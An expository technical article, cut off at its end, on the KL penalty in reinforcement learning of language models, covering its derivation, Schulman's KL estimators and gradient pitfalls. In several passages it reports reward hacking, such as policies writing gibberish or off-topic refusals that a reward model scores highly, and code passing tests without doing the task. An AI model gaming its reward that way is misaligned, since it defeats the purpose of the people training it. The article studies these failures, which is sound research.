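# The KL penalty in reinforcement learning of language models: how it is estimated, and why reasoning recipes drop it

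## What the KL penalty is and what it was meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers turn a language model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can move the model far from its starting point, so many training setups subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, from the reward. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and a frozen earlier copy. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

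Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took the KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues and used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first attempts to train a language model on human judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes it as the most popular restraint in that kind of training. However, many recipes for training reasoning models set it to zero.

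### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To write a response it draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

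In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives probabilities to actions, and here the policy is π. The setting is simpler than the textbook case of a robot acting step by step in a changing world. Lambert explains that the prompts usually come from a fixed dataset, a response doesn't affect the next prompt, and one reward arrives for the complete response, so the whole response counts as a single action.

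Training tries to raise the expected reward, E[r(x,y)], where the average runs over responses drawn from π. Nobody can add up all possible responses, so training code estimates the gradient from samples. Because ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇E[r] = Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = E[ r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

This is the policy gradient. The vector ∇log π(y|x), called the score, is the direction to change the model's parameters to make response y more likely. In practice, the code samples responses, multiplies each one's score by its reward, and averages the results. The score averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities must sum to one, so subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the typical reward for that prompt, doesn't change the expected gradient. It can also make the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus its baseline is called the advantage.

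### Two directions of KL divergence

Write π_ref for the reference policy, the frozen model from which the penalty measures distance. Usually it is the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. For a given prompt,

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

KL(π, π_ref) is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping the arguments gives KL(π_ref, π), which averages the opposite log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference. The two values can be very different.

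The penalty uses KL(π, π_ref), which penalizes a policy heavily for taking up things the reference almost never writes, but only lightly for dropping things the reference often writes. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two good phrasings of an answer, and training leaves the policy with only one. KL(π, π_ref) is then log 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref, π) is infinite, because the reference still produces a phrasing that the policy never does. Now suppose the reference writes nonsense once in a thousand responses and the policy comes to write it half the time. KL(π, π_ref) is then about 2.8 nats, and KL(π_ref, π) is only about 0.7.

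Lambert calls KL(π, π_ref) the reverse KL, which makes KL(π_ref, π) the forward KL. Papers use these names inconsistently, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name. Even papers that agree on the names may use a different second distribution. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "reverse KL" for the divergence of the policy from the best possible policy rather than from the reference.

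### The penalized objective and its optimum

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r with r − β log(π/π_ref), where the coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence costs in units of reward. (The log-ratio on one sampled response is the simplest estimate of the divergence, later labelled k1.) Averaged over the policy's responses, this gives the objective that most of the later literature shares:

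J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The policy that maximizes it has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Put both terms inside one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y|x) − log( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The product π_ref · exp(r/β) looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z(x), and divide by it:

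π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the previous line gives the identity that Chen and colleagues use:

J(π) = −β · KL(π, π*) + β · log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its arguments match, so π* is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove the same result for rewards from an automatic checker. They also point out that if the reference gives a response zero probability, so does π*, however high the reward, because any policy that produced that response would have infinite divergence from the reference.

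What β does is easiest to see by comparing two responses, a and b:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

The ratio of two responses' probabilities stays close to the reference's when β is large, but the reward quickly dominates as β shrinks. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a variance of one over the reference's responses and used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles. At that setting, a summary that scores one standard deviation higher than another gains a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in relative probability. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03, which makes the factor around 3 × 10¹⁴. These factors are less extreme than they look, because the log-probabilities of whole responses can already differ by tens of nats under the reference. Still, they show that the optimum can be far from the reference even when the coefficient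 sounds cautious.

Actual training may stop well short of that optimum. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best achievable reward at each level of divergence, a policy trained on two million samples fell clearly below it, and longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence instead of a fixed β, using 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another. The code raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per update.

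### The reasons given in work on human feedback

In these early projects, the reward came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of several responses a person would prefer. Three arguments for the penalty recur in this work, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books, using a classifier's rating of how positive the writing was as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy continued quite different passages with the same disfluent string of words, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated such continuations 99.97 percent positive.

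A small rearrangement shows which part of the penalty prevents this:

−β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The first term on the right rewards variety, and the second rewards text to which the reference gives high probability. Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus with no reference in it, and the output was slightly more varied but still gibberish, so fluency evidently depends on the second term. As a rough calculation, suppose the reference gives each of 24 nonsense tokens a probability of one in ten thousand. A policy that always writes that string has a divergence of about 221 nats. At β = 0.1, this gives a penalty of about 22 units of reward, which outweighs the classifier's reward of about 8.

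A coding error in the same project showed that a model can write fluently while producing the kind of text its reward model rates worst. The error flipped the sign of the reward, and also flipped the KL term in a way that still held the policy to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the opening passage. If the error had affected only the reward, the text would probably have been incoherent, but the KL penalty kept it fluent.

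The second argument is that the reward model is unreliable on text far from the reference's. It learns from human comparisons of a limited range of responses, mostly ones that resemble the reference's, so its scores for very different text are guesses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of two reasons for the KL term. The other is to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. In the paper's experiments, labelers liked the summaries less once optimization had gone far enough, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that this helped with summarization but made no clear difference on the simpler writing tasks, and it made their software much harder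 to run and debug.

The third argument for the penalty is that it helps the model retain its existing abilities, but the early evidence is mostly against this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, a loss the paper calls an alignment tax. Raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, and it sharply reduced the reward. Measuring divergence from the original GPT-3, rather than from the fine-tuned model that entered reinforcement learning, gave similar results. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better. At a suitable strength, it reversed the losses on both benchmarks with little reduction in reward, although the final models still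 trailed GPT-3 on some tasks. A likely explanation is that the penalty averages over responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly limit changes in the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

### What a small β was expected to do

Without the penalty, the objective is just the expected reward, which a policy can maximize by putting all its probability on one top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, called this distribution collapse and considered it a flaw in plain reward maximization as a goal for language models. If the reward model misjudges unfamiliar text, that single response may well be one that exploits its mistakes. Researchers therefore generally expected a small β to lead to collapse and exploitation of the reward, and a β of zero to lead to both quickly.

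Several experiments supported this. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02, even with pretraining text mixed into training. *SuperHF* (2023) varied only the coefficient and recorded an average reward of −2.86 at zero and −1.85 at 0.2. The paper attributes the lower reward to unstable training, which is a different failure from exploitation because the unpenalized run did worse on the reward it was optimizing. The other settings had been tuned for the best penalized run, which probably put small coefficients at a disadvantage. The same paper also has an example of exploitation. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, a model trained by the paper's alternative method with a coefficient of zero replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave close variants of that reply to nearly every provocative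 prompt and to some harmless ones.

The damage from a small β depended on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance fell steeply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters, but considerably less when it had 70 billion. The run with the lowest β did best on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the better response, but markedly worse on school mathematics. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the high AlpacaEval 2 score is roughly what over-fitting to the reward would produce. This evidence suggests that β partly corrected for a weak reward model, and that a better reward model needed a smaller penalty.

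### PPO, GRPO and the three policies

The early projects optimized their objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017. Most reasoning recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, or a variant of it. Both algorithms have a separate mechanism for limiting how far the policy moves, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty.

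Generating responses is slow, so training code usually produces a large batch and takes several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the policy that wrote the responses, π_old, is no longer the policy in training, π. To correct for this, the algorithms weight each token by the importance ratio ρ = π/π_old, which is above one for tokens that have become more likely since the batch was written. With A for the advantage, they maximize

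min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip forces ρ into the stated range and ε is a small number, often 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has already passed 1 + ε, the expression is flat and the token contributes no further gradient. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio is below 1 − ε. Clipping is therefore a looser limit than it sounds. It removes the incentive to push a token further on this batch, but updates aimed at other tokens can still move it.

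The two algorithms differ in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains an additional network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO drops that network and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

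Training with the penalty thus involves the current policy π, the sampling policy π_old and the reference policy π_ref. Clipping limits how far π moves from π_old, which is replaced with every batch. The penalty limits how far π moves from π_ref, which is normally fixed. In the writing tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, a run used two million samples in batches of 1,024, so the sampling policy changed almost two thousand times. Even if clipping keeps each step small, that many steps can move π far from π_ref, and only the penalty discourages this.

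### Learned and verifiable rewards

Lambert argues that over-optimization is unavoidable in training on human feedback because the reward is a learned model that only approximates what people want. Reasoning models mostly train on verifiable rewards instead. A program scores each response by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the submitted code against tests.

This weakens the second of the original arguments more than the others. A checker that compares numbers is as accurate on strange solutions as on familiar ones, so its scores don't become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. Checkers can still be wrong, for example when a program passes the tests without doing what the task asked. A checker that reads only the final answer also doesn't reward legible working, so the argument from fluency still applies, at least in theory. The penalty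 also adds computation throughout training, because the reference model must process every response to supply its log-probabilities.

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether the penalty helps models retain their other abilities when trained with verifiable rewards. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, once with β = 0.05 and once with β = 0, and measured the gain on the training task and the loss on other tasks. The trade-off was similar with and without the penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues attribute the small losses in reinforcement learning to training on the model's own current responses, rather than on fixed examples as in supervised training.

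## Estimating the size of the divergence from samples

KL(π, π_ref) is an average over every response the policy could write, and there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ possible responses exactly 1,000 tokens long. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that computing the divergence exactly is hard even for some much simpler language models built from finite-state machines, and they don't expect an efficient exact method to exist for neural ones. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from a sample of responses.

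The problem does split into smaller pieces. Write hₜ for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ|hₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|hₜ) )

Now hold hₜ fixed and average over the next token. Each term becomes a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which gives

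KL(π, π_ref) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|hₜ), π_ref(·|hₜ) ) ], with y drawn from π

Each inner divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, which can be computed exactly. The outer average is over all the prefixes the policy might write, so it can only be estimated by sampling. At each position in a sampled response, the code can either compute the inner divergence or estimate it from the one token the policy wrote there. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as applying a one-token formula at each position and adding up the results.

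### Schulman's three estimators

The names of the common one-token formulas come from Schulman's 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. It assumes that the code can look up the probability of any sample under both distributions but can't sum over all outcomes. One reason Schulman gave for estimating from samples is that the code only has to store one log-probability per sample, which is reasonable if the KL is just a diagnostic. He compared how well each formula measures the divergence, but a formula that measures it well can still have the wrong gradient when training code differentiates it.

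Write r for the ratio π_ref/π at the sampled token. (This r is a ratio of probabilities and has nothing to do with the reward r(x,y).) The simplest estimator is the log-ratio itself:

k1 = −log r

The log-ratio's average over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition, so it is an unbiased estimator. A KL divergence is never negative, but a single log-ratio is negative whenever the reference model assigns the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. If the two distributions are close, this happens on about half of the samples, and the large positive and negative values mostly cancel, leaving a small estimate.

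The second formula squares the log-ratio, so that every sample counts as a distance:

k2 = ½(log r)²

This is never negative, but its average is not quite the divergence. To see how far off it is, note that r averages to one over the policy's samples, because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. Expanding r as the exponential of log r gives

E[log r] + E[½(log r)²] + E[(log r)³]/6 + … = 0

and therefore

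KL(π, π_ref) = E[k2] + E[(log r)³]/6 + …

The bias of k2 starts at third order in the log-ratio, so it shrinks quickly as the policies approach each other. Schulman explains this more generally by noting that the average of k2 belongs to a family called f-divergences. When two distributions are close, every smooth f-divergence is approximately a constant times KL, and for k2 that constant is one.

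The third formula keeps the average of k1 and tries to remove its noise with a control variate. This is an extra term that has a known average of zero and tends to be low when the original estimate is high. The quantity r − 1 fits, so −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any constant λ. The λ with the least variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman instead set λ = 1, which has a different advantage. The curve log r never rises above its tangent line r − 1, so the result is never negative:

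k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The same expression had already appeared in a 2018 paper by Nielsen and Hadjeres, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026).

### A two-outcome example

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats

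The ratio r is 0.625 for the first token and 2.5 for the second, which leads to these values:

| Estimator | First token (probability 0.8) | Second token (probability 0.2) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

The standard deviation of k1 is almost three times the KL divergence it estimates. The k2 estimator varies least of the three, but its mean is about 11 percent too low. The k3 estimator has the correct mean, and its standard deviation is about a third of k1's.

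Schulman ran a similar comparison on two bell curves of equal width, using ten million samples. He gave the bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true divergence:

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

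At the smaller divergence, k1 needs 40,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 10 percent of the true value, while k3 needs about 200. At the larger one, k1 needs 400 and k3 about 290, so most of k3's advantage disappears. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2, since it was unbiased and no noisier in either case.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, plotted how the error falls as more samples are averaged. They used random policies over 100 outcomes, each made by adding Gaussian noise to the reference's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This puts the typical divergence near Schulman's larger value. Across 100 simulations, k2 and k3 both had a lower mean squared error than k1 when there were few samples. As the number of samples grew, k1 and k3 kept improving, while k2 levelled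 off because of its bias and became less accurate than k1. Overall, k3 was more accurate than k1.

The two-outcome example behaves the same way. k2 has the lowest mean squared error up to about 55 samples, and k3 has the lowest after that. k1 becomes more accurate than k2 only at about 700 samples. A training batch usually contains many thousands of tokens, so for a divergence averaged over the whole batch, the bias of k2 is likely to matter more than its low variance.

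All of these comparisons assume that the samples come from π itself. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the formula still gives a nonnegative number on tokens from any other source, but it estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. In training, the tokens often come from a slightly older policy.

### Where k3 becomes unreliable

Schulman's tests stop at half a nat, and the advantage of k3 doesn't last much beyond that. Amini and colleagues prove a formula for the covariance between k1 and r − 1, from which the variance of k3 follows:

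Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 · [ KL(π, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π) ]

For Schulman's bell curves, this makes k3 noisier than k1 once the true divergence passes about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats, k1's standard deviation equals the true divergence, and k3's is 3.5 times as large.

The problem is Var(r), because r has no upper limit and becomes very large when the policy samples a token to which it gives far less probability than the reference does. k3 then grows with r itself, while k1 changes only with its logarithm. If the policy's probabilities in the example are changed to 0.999 and 0.001, with the reference still at 0.5 each, the true divergence is about 0.69. k3 is 0.19 on 999 samples in a thousand and 493 on the remaining one. Its average is still correct, but about nine in ten batches of 100 samples will miss the rare token and give an estimate of 0.19. The standard deviation is 15.6 for k3 and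 only 0.22 for k1.

If the policy gave the second token zero probability, k3 would be 0.19 on every sample, so there would be no noise to reveal the error. The ratio r averages to one only if the policy gives some probability to every output the reference can produce. A language model's probabilities are rarely exactly zero, but a very rare token may be missing from a finite batch, just as an impossible one would be.

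The estimate also depends on whether the code applies the formula to each token or to the whole response. For k1 the results are the same, because log-ratios add. But if a response has 100 tokens and r is 1.1 at each of them, summing k3 over the tokens gives 0.47. The ratio for the whole response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,780, and k3 computed from that is about 13,770. Both versions of k3 have the correct average, but the whole-response version depends on extremely rare, extremely large values. Whole-response k2 can be far too large on average, because its mean is at least half the square of the divergence. For a divergence of 6.76 nats, that is at least 22.8.

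Amini and colleagues measured the whole-response version of k3 on real models. The reference was GPT-2 trained on movie reviews, and the policy was the same model tuned further to write positive reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 short review openings from the policy. With one sample per opening, k1 gave an overall estimate of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The noise was worst on neutral and negative openings, where the policy occasionally produced the kind of negative review that the reference produced often.

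The low mean of 6.28 looks like bias, although k3 is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability in computing r − 1. Missing some of the rare large values would also lower the mean. They also tried fitting the control variate's λ to 1,000 samples instead of fixing it at one. This brought the mean back to 6.76, but the standard deviation was again 0.16, so even a tuned control variate didn't help at this distance. The result is a strong argument against using k3 on whole responses, but a weaker one against the common per-token version, where each ratio covers one token and can't build up over hundreds of them.

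The exponential in k3 can overflow even for a single token. Programmers commonly prevent this by clamping the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3, as *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) describes. The clamp limits how much one token can contribute, but it biases the estimate. The penalty also has no gradient for tokens whose log-ratio is outside the range, so it doesn't affect training on them.

Rounding errors appear when the two policies are nearly identical, as they are at the start of training. In one of Amos's examples, the log-ratio is 10⁻⁸ and the correct value of k3 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the direct formula in 32-bit arithmetic returns zero. A small log-ratio can also round to zero earlier, if the code rounds the two log-probabilities separately before subtracting them. This affects all three estimators. Amos recommends subtracting the models' raw scores first and computing k3 from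 a series expansion. Errors of this size make little difference to a reported divergence. They grow at lower precision, but Amos did not measure their effect on training.

### Summing over the next token

All three formulas use only the token that the policy happened to write, although the model calculated a probability for every token in the vocabulary before choosing it. Amini and colleagues use those probabilities through a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given some of the available information. They keep the sampled prefix hₜ but replace the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence at that position:

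Σₜ Σᵥ π(v|hₜ) · log( π(v|hₜ) / π_ref(v|hₜ) )

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the expression inside the average in the token-by-token formula for KL(π, π_ref), so the estimator is unbiased. It can't be negative either, because every term in the outer sum is a KL divergence. In the two-outcome example it gives 0.193 every time. On longer responses some noise remains, because different samples pass through different prefixes.

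In the movie-review experiment, the new estimator had the same mean as k1, 6.76 nats, but a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.16, roughly halving the variance. With ten samples per opening, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the new estimator and 0.05 for k1. Amini and colleagues also derived a matching estimator of the gradient and used it in reinforcement learning on the same task. They trained 18 models with each method, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models with the best available trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76 percent came from the new method. Its results were also more consistent across five repeated runs. These were small models on a simple task, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to long reasoning.

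The paper also states a theorem that this estimator never has more variance than k1. That holds at any single position, but it can fail for a whole response. Suppose the policy stops after one token with probability 0.8, and the reference with probability 0.5. Otherwise, each writes one more token and then stops. The policy always chooses the same second token, which the reference chooses a quarter of the time. The short and long responses then have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy, and 0.5 and 0.125 under the reference. The log-ratio is log 1.6, or 0.470, for both responses, so k1 is exactly right on every sample. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.193 for the short response and 1.579 for the long one. It is correct on average, but it has positive variance while k1 has none.

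In this example, a low log-ratio at the first token is always followed by a high one at the second, so the two cancel in k1. Averaging each position separately destroys the cancellation. The published proof does not account for this because one step treats the terms at different positions as if they came from independent responses. Such neat cancellation is probably unusual in real models, and the measured variance did fall, but the improvement is not guaranteed and has to be checked.

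The main practical obstacle is memory. The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, as Amini and colleagues show, but a simple implementation has to store the full next-token distribution at every position for both policies. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put typical vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. For a response of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, one model's distributions take up 4.8 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with 32 kilobytes for the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens alone.

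*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that computes the exact sum without storing the full distributions, by working through the vocabulary in blocks and keeping only running totals. Zhang and Ba save memory by computing the sum exactly for only the k most likely tokens, with k chosen by the user, and estimating the rest from one token sampled from the remainder. The estimate is unbiased for any k, and the memory per position grows with k instead of with the vocabulary. A few tokens usually have most of the probability, so a small k can be enough. They tested this on question answering with a search engine, using a penalty based on KL(π_ref, π) and k = 32. Average accuracy was 42.3 percent with the sampled token and 42.2 percent without it.

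## Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

A training step uses only the gradient of the loss, so a KL estimate added to the loss affects the model only through its derivative. An estimator whose average equals the true KL can still have a derivative that points in the wrong direction or averages to zero. Tang and Munos raised this issue about several open-source projects and the published pseudocode of GRPO, which adds k3 to the loss.

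### Two parts of the gradient

Let k be any estimate that the code computes from a sampled token or response y. Its average over the policy's samples is Σ π(y) k(y). Training changes both factors in this sum, so the product rule gives two terms. With ∇π = π ∇log π, they are

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

The gradient of the average estimate, ∇E[k], is the sum of two terms. The direct term, E[∇k], measures how the estimate changes on fixed samples. The sampling term, E[k · ∇log π], measures how the average changes because the policy produces different samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this as a general theorem about averages over a policy. An ordinary reward has no direct term, because a checker's score for a given response doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Its gradient is the sampling term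 alone, which is the policy gradient. A KL estimate contains log π, which does depend on the parameters, so both terms can matter.

Training code normally computes only one of the gradient's two terms. When the penalty is in the loss, automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every recorded calculation. It can't differentiate the drawing of a token, so it treats the samples as fixed data and returns the direct term. When the penalty is in the reward, the code treats the estimate as a constant and subtracts it from the reward. The policy gradient then multiplies that constant by the score, which gives the sampling term. Shah and colleagues point out that putting the same estimate in both places would recover the full gradient, up to a normalizing factor.

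### Each estimator in each place

For k1 the direct term is zero. The reference is frozen, so ∇k1 is just the score ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The sampling term must then be the whole gradient:

∇KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π ]

Any correct implementation must match this on average. The common options also all multiply the score by some number, and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares them by that multiplier.

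The two-outcome example, with policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and reference probabilities of 0.5 each, makes the comparison concrete. Differentiate by the first token's logit. The score is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when the policy samples the first token and −0.8 when it samples the second. The true gradient is

0.8 · 0.470 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.916) · (−0.8) = 0.222

Training moves against the penalty's gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the first token's logit and brings its probability back toward 0.5. As before, r is the ratio π_ref/π at the sampled token.

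| Estimator and placement | Multiplier of the score | Expected gradient for one token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 1 | zero | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −log r | ∇KL(π, π_ref) | 0.222 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | ∇KL(π_ref, π) | 0.300 |
| k1 in the reward | −log r | ∇KL(π, π_ref) | 0.222 |
| k2 in the reward | ½(log r)² | neither KL gradient | −0.050 |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | ∇KL(π, π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref, π) | −0.078 |

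The most direct estimator of the divergence, k1, is useless in the loss. The reference drops out when the code differentiates k1, so the gradient can't direct the policy toward it. The gradient averages zero but still adds noise. In the example, the gradient from a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.4, and a larger β increases it.

Although the k2 estimator has the wrong average, its direct term happens to give the correct KL gradient. If the code also included the sampling term, −0.050, it would get 0.172, the gradient of k2's average, which is a slightly different divergence. Liu and colleagues present the match between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward as new, although Tang and Munos had derived it a few months earlier.

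For k3 in the loss, the part of the gradient that survives averaging is −E[r · ∇log π]. The ratio r converts an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference's, so this equals −Σ π_ref ∇log π, the gradient of KL(π_ref, π). The penalty therefore pulls the policy toward the reference, but it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) instead of KL(π, π_ref). *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of training one model to imitate another, derives both gradients for a single logit, and its formulas confirm the numbers. The gradient of KL(π_ref, π) is π(v) − π_ref(v), or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 here. The gradient of KL(π, π_ref) is π(v) times the difference between the token's log-ratio and the whole divergence, or 0.8 · (0.470 − 0.193) = 0.222.

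Tang and Munos also show that k3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference only because of its control variate, r − 1. With the general form −log r + λ(r − 1) in the loss, the expected gradient is λ∇KL(π_ref, π). Setting λ to 2 would double the penalty, setting it to zero would remove the penalty, and a negative value would push the policy away from the reference. None of these changes would affect the average estimate. Tang and Munos therefore call k3 in the loss a bug, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice. Penalizing KL(π_ref, π) is legitimate, but papers that describe k3 in the loss as a penalty on KL(π, π_ref) are describing a different objective from the one they optimize.

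With k3 in the reward, the example's gradient has the wrong sign. The code penalizes each token by its k3, which is positive whether the policy overuses or underuses the token. Here k3 is 0.095 for the first token and 0.584 for the second, which the policy already chooses too rarely, so training makes the second token even rarer. The sign isn't wrong for every pair of distributions. If the policy's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 and the reference's are 0.2 and 0.8, k3 in the reward gives a gradient of 0.035, which pulls toward the reference, but much more weakly than the true gradient of 0.235. Near the reference the pull almost disappears, because the gradients of the two KL directions nearly cancel.

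The two terms for k3 sum to the correct gradient, 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. Their sum equals the gradient from k1 in the reward on every sample, since (1 − r) + (r − 1 − log r) = −log r. The full gradient of k3 for a single token is therefore as noisy as that of k1 in the reward, so the control variate that made k3 a better estimate of the divergence does not reduce the noise in this gradient.

### How far apart the two penalties can be

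When the policy is close to the reference, 1 − r and −log r are almost equal, so k3 in the loss behaves nearly like the intended penalty. The two values diverge as the policy moves away. If the policy makes a token 1,000 times likelier than the reference does, the correct multiplier is 6.9, but k3 in the loss gives 0.999 and can never exceed 1. If the policy makes a token 1,000 times less likely, the correct multiplier is −6.9, but k3 in the loss gives −999. Liu and colleagues conclude that this penalty is too weak on text that the policy makes much likelier than the reference does, and that it can cause extremely large updates on text that the policy makes much less likely.

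The weakness matters for the problem the penalty originally addressed. Suppose again that the reference writes nonsense once in a thousand responses and the policy writes it half the time. If we treat nonsense versus sense as a two-way choice, the gradient of KL(π, π_ref) with respect to the nonsense logit is 1.73, while the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) is only 0.50.

k3 in the loss is sometimes the stronger penalty. For the earlier policy with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, against a reference of 0.5 each, the gradient for the first token's logit is 0.007 under KL(π, π_ref) and 0.499 under KL(π_ref, π), about 70 times as large. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) proves more generally that the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) with respect to a position's logits vanishes only when the two distributions match, while that of KL(π, π_ref) can approach zero even when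 they are far apart. But nearly all of the 0.499 in the example comes from the token that the policy samples once in a thousand times. Most small batches will miss that token and produce a very weak penalty, and an occasional batch will produce an enormous one. The variance of the multiplier 1 − r is Var(r), which also made k3 unreliable as an estimate.

### A different optimum

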